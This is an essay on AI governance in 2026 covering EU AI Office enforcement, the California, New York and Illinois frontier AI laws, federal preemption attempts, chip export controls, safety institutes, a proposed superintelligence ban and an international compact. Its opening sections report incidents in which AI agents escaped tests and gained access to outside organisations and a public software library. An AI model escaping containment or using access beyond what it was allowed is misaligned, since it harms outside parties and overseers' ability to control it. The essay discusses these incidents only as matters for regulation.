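The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. If the answers are not good enough, the office can evaluate a model itself.

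In October the office turned to the attack on Hugging Face and to a second incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. If cooperation had been entirely voluntary, the companies could have declined to provide more.

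Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month or possibly in January. Its sources thought the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission had confirmed only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

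Another case shows how much the Act depends on companies reporting honestly, since a reporting deadline is of little use if the regulator doesn't know that anything has happened. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required.

The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. SB 53 leaves other laws in force, so the state isn't limited to that law's small fines. A court can also judge whether a company's precautions were good enough, which SB 53 does not address. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and may take years, while the models change every few months.

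It is too early to say whether any of this has made AI safer. No investigation has produced a fine, and the companies had already tightened their security for their own reasons. The clearest effect so far is that regulators have obtained information they would otherwise lack.

### How the bills changed

People who expect policy to give way to industry can point to the history of these laws. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, and its successors were all weakened before they passed.

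| Law | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Audits from 2030, fines up to $10 million, main duties from $100 million in revenue | No audits, fines up to $1 million, main duties from $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million, and a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, and no such ban |
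| Illinois SB 315 | Main duties from 2027 | Main duties from 2028, with the audits intact |

The removal of New York's ban mattered most, because the ban was the only rule in the table that could have stopped a release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports the reduction in fines, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that California's text replaced much of the original.

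Some of the changes were reasonable. A higher revenue threshold spares small companies, and using the same definitions in several states saves everyone work. New York also kept a few things that California lacks, such as an office that can write further reporting rules without new legislation.

Illinois is the best evidence on the other side. It adopted the audits California had dropped and will start them two years earlier than California had planned. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Lawmakers did make late concessions, some to Anthropic. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the concessions clarified the auditors' qualifications, protected company secrets and ruled out private lawsuits.

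The industry was also divided. Anthropic supported SB 53, while several technology and business associations opposed it or wanted changes. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Groups on the two sides of the argument together spent well over $100 million in the midterm elections. By comparison, OpenAI declared $1.76 million of ordinary federal lobbying in 2024. The election money probably made some legislators more cautious, but Illinois still passed the strictest of the three laws in an election year.

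None of this shows that the promise of a technical fix displaced policy. Opponents of these bills mainly argued that they would slow innovation, burden companies or help China. Voluntary safety work helped the laws to pass, because legislators could take the frameworks that companies had already adopted and make them compulsory. One reason given in SB 53 for doing so is that some developers' voluntary reporting was not good enough.

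### The attempt to override the states

Opponents of state AI regulation have also tried to block it through federal action. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. An attempt to add a similar ban to a defence bill failed that December. President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and by December 2026 none of these efforts had overridden the three laws described here.

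The best argument for a single federal law is that fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow, and that a model trained in one state can do harm in all the others. But this is a reason to replace state laws with a federal one, not to remove them without a replacement. Illinois's law allows for such a change by letting companies follow an equivalent federal rule instead, provided that the rule also requires independent audits.

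Some members of Congress are considering something similar. Under a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026). It is only a draft, but it suggests that federal action need not be weaker than what the states have done.

### Making companies show what they know

After the 2024 veto, Newsom asked a group of experts what California should do instead. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, became the basis for SB 53. It recommends openness about safety practices, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents.

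The report defends this approach with historical comparisons. Tobacco and oil companies publicly disputed dangers that they privately knew about, and earlier disclosure might have saved many lives. In the internet's case, early design choices, including weak security, became very hard to reverse. This is Collingridge's dilemma, and it is a reason to start early with modest rules.

The comparison with tobacco fits some AI dangers well and others poorly. If a company's tests show that a model can help make a virus more contagious, requiring the company to disclose the results informs people who can act on them. But developers may not know whether a model has the right aims, and they can't disclose what they don't know. Disclosure also helps only if someone responds to it, and people can't individually opt out of an epidemic the way smokers could quit once they learned the truth about cigarettes.

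### Resilience or non-proliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments should concentrate on AI models. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes non-proliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, from resilience, which prepares society to withstand misuse and accidents.

One of their arguments is that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. The same persuasive email may be marketing or an attempt to steal a password. Email providers are better placed to stop the attack because they can see who is sending the message and to how many people. Restricting the model would hamper honest users, while criminals could switch to another one.

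Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that non-proliferation makes society more fragile. If governments allow only a few companies to build powerful models, a flaw in one model affects everyone who depends on it, and the companies' power becomes a danger in itself. As AI becomes cheaper to develop, keeping it from spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls. They prefer measures that help whatever happens, such as stronger computer security, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government.

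This is good advice wherever defence is practical. It is close to Buterin's approach, and it doesn't require agreement on how dangerous AI will become. It is weaker where one successful attack could kill millions, so it would still be worth delaying the day when anyone can get expert help to make a new virus.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to have time to adapt, because organisations usually take decades to reorganise their work around a new technology. That may be right about the economy, but the break-ins of 2026 did not depend on customers adopting the agents, which were still in testing. Better security at the victims' end might have stopped the break-ins, which supports the case for resilience. Better containment by the developers might also have stopped them, and a government can require both.

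### Controlling the chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, in order to slow China's progress in AI. If the computing power behind the leading models quadruples each year, a country limited to a quarter of that power is about a year behind. If smuggling and legal sales raise its share to half, the gap shrinks to six months. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Trump also loosened the controls in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the U.S. government.

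Such a lead reduces the risk of catastrophe only if somebody uses it well. American companies could spend the extra months on safety work or on getting further ahead. The controls do nothing about accidents in American laboratories, and they may persuade China that any proposal to limit AI is an attempt to keep China behind, which would make a treaty harder to reach.

Export controls can even delay safety testing. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders, and that an EU official admitted it could happen again.

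### Public institutes

Governments also need people who can judge a model for themselves. Britain founded the first AI safety institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American equivalent in 2024, which is 2% of the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a company a large developer under the state laws. The EU's AI Office has about 125 staff to oversee the whole industry. Benifei and Pandit both think the office needs more people and expertise.

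Testing methods are a public good, so the case for funding them with taxes is strong. An institute can also publish findings that a company might prefer not to disclose, such as the British institute's report that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. But the British and American institutes cannot block a release, and they rely largely on companies for access. They complement laws like California's, which require companies to produce documents that take expertise to evaluate. A regulator without expert staff must take the company's word for what those documents mean.

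### Banning superintelligence

All of these measures assume that companies will keep building more capable models. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would instead outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. The bill has not become law.

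The case for a ban is that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, audits will only document the problem, and not building it is the only remedy that requires no scientific breakthrough. A ban would also apply equally to every American company, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival by holding back. Frontier training needs huge data centres, which officials can find.

The difficulty is deciding what to forbid. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill's definitions would make today's AI illegal. Casar has since proposed a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, but that would also be hard to define, because AI systems already do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. The temptation to break a ban would also be strong, because few technologies have promised as much money or military power. An American ban would not stop a Chinese laboratory,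 but it might still be worthwhile if American companies are closest to the danger.

### The Manchester Compact

A ban or pause would hold better if rival countries accepted it too. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, has separately offered to bring the leading laboratories together to discuss the pace of development.

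The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States and China both belong to it. Sharing information about incidents is also a modest first step. It requires much less of a rival than the Baruch Plan did, and each country would benefit from learning how the others' systems had failed. But Trump opposes regulating the industry, and a government that distrusts its rivals will want to know who does the independent checks. The Biological Weapons Convention showed how easily a country can cheat without such checks.

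Britain also risks going years without its own AI law. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, although a parliamentary committee called for a British law in September. Negotiating those principles among 20 governments could take years. California, New York, Illinois and the EU legislated without waiting for an international agreement.
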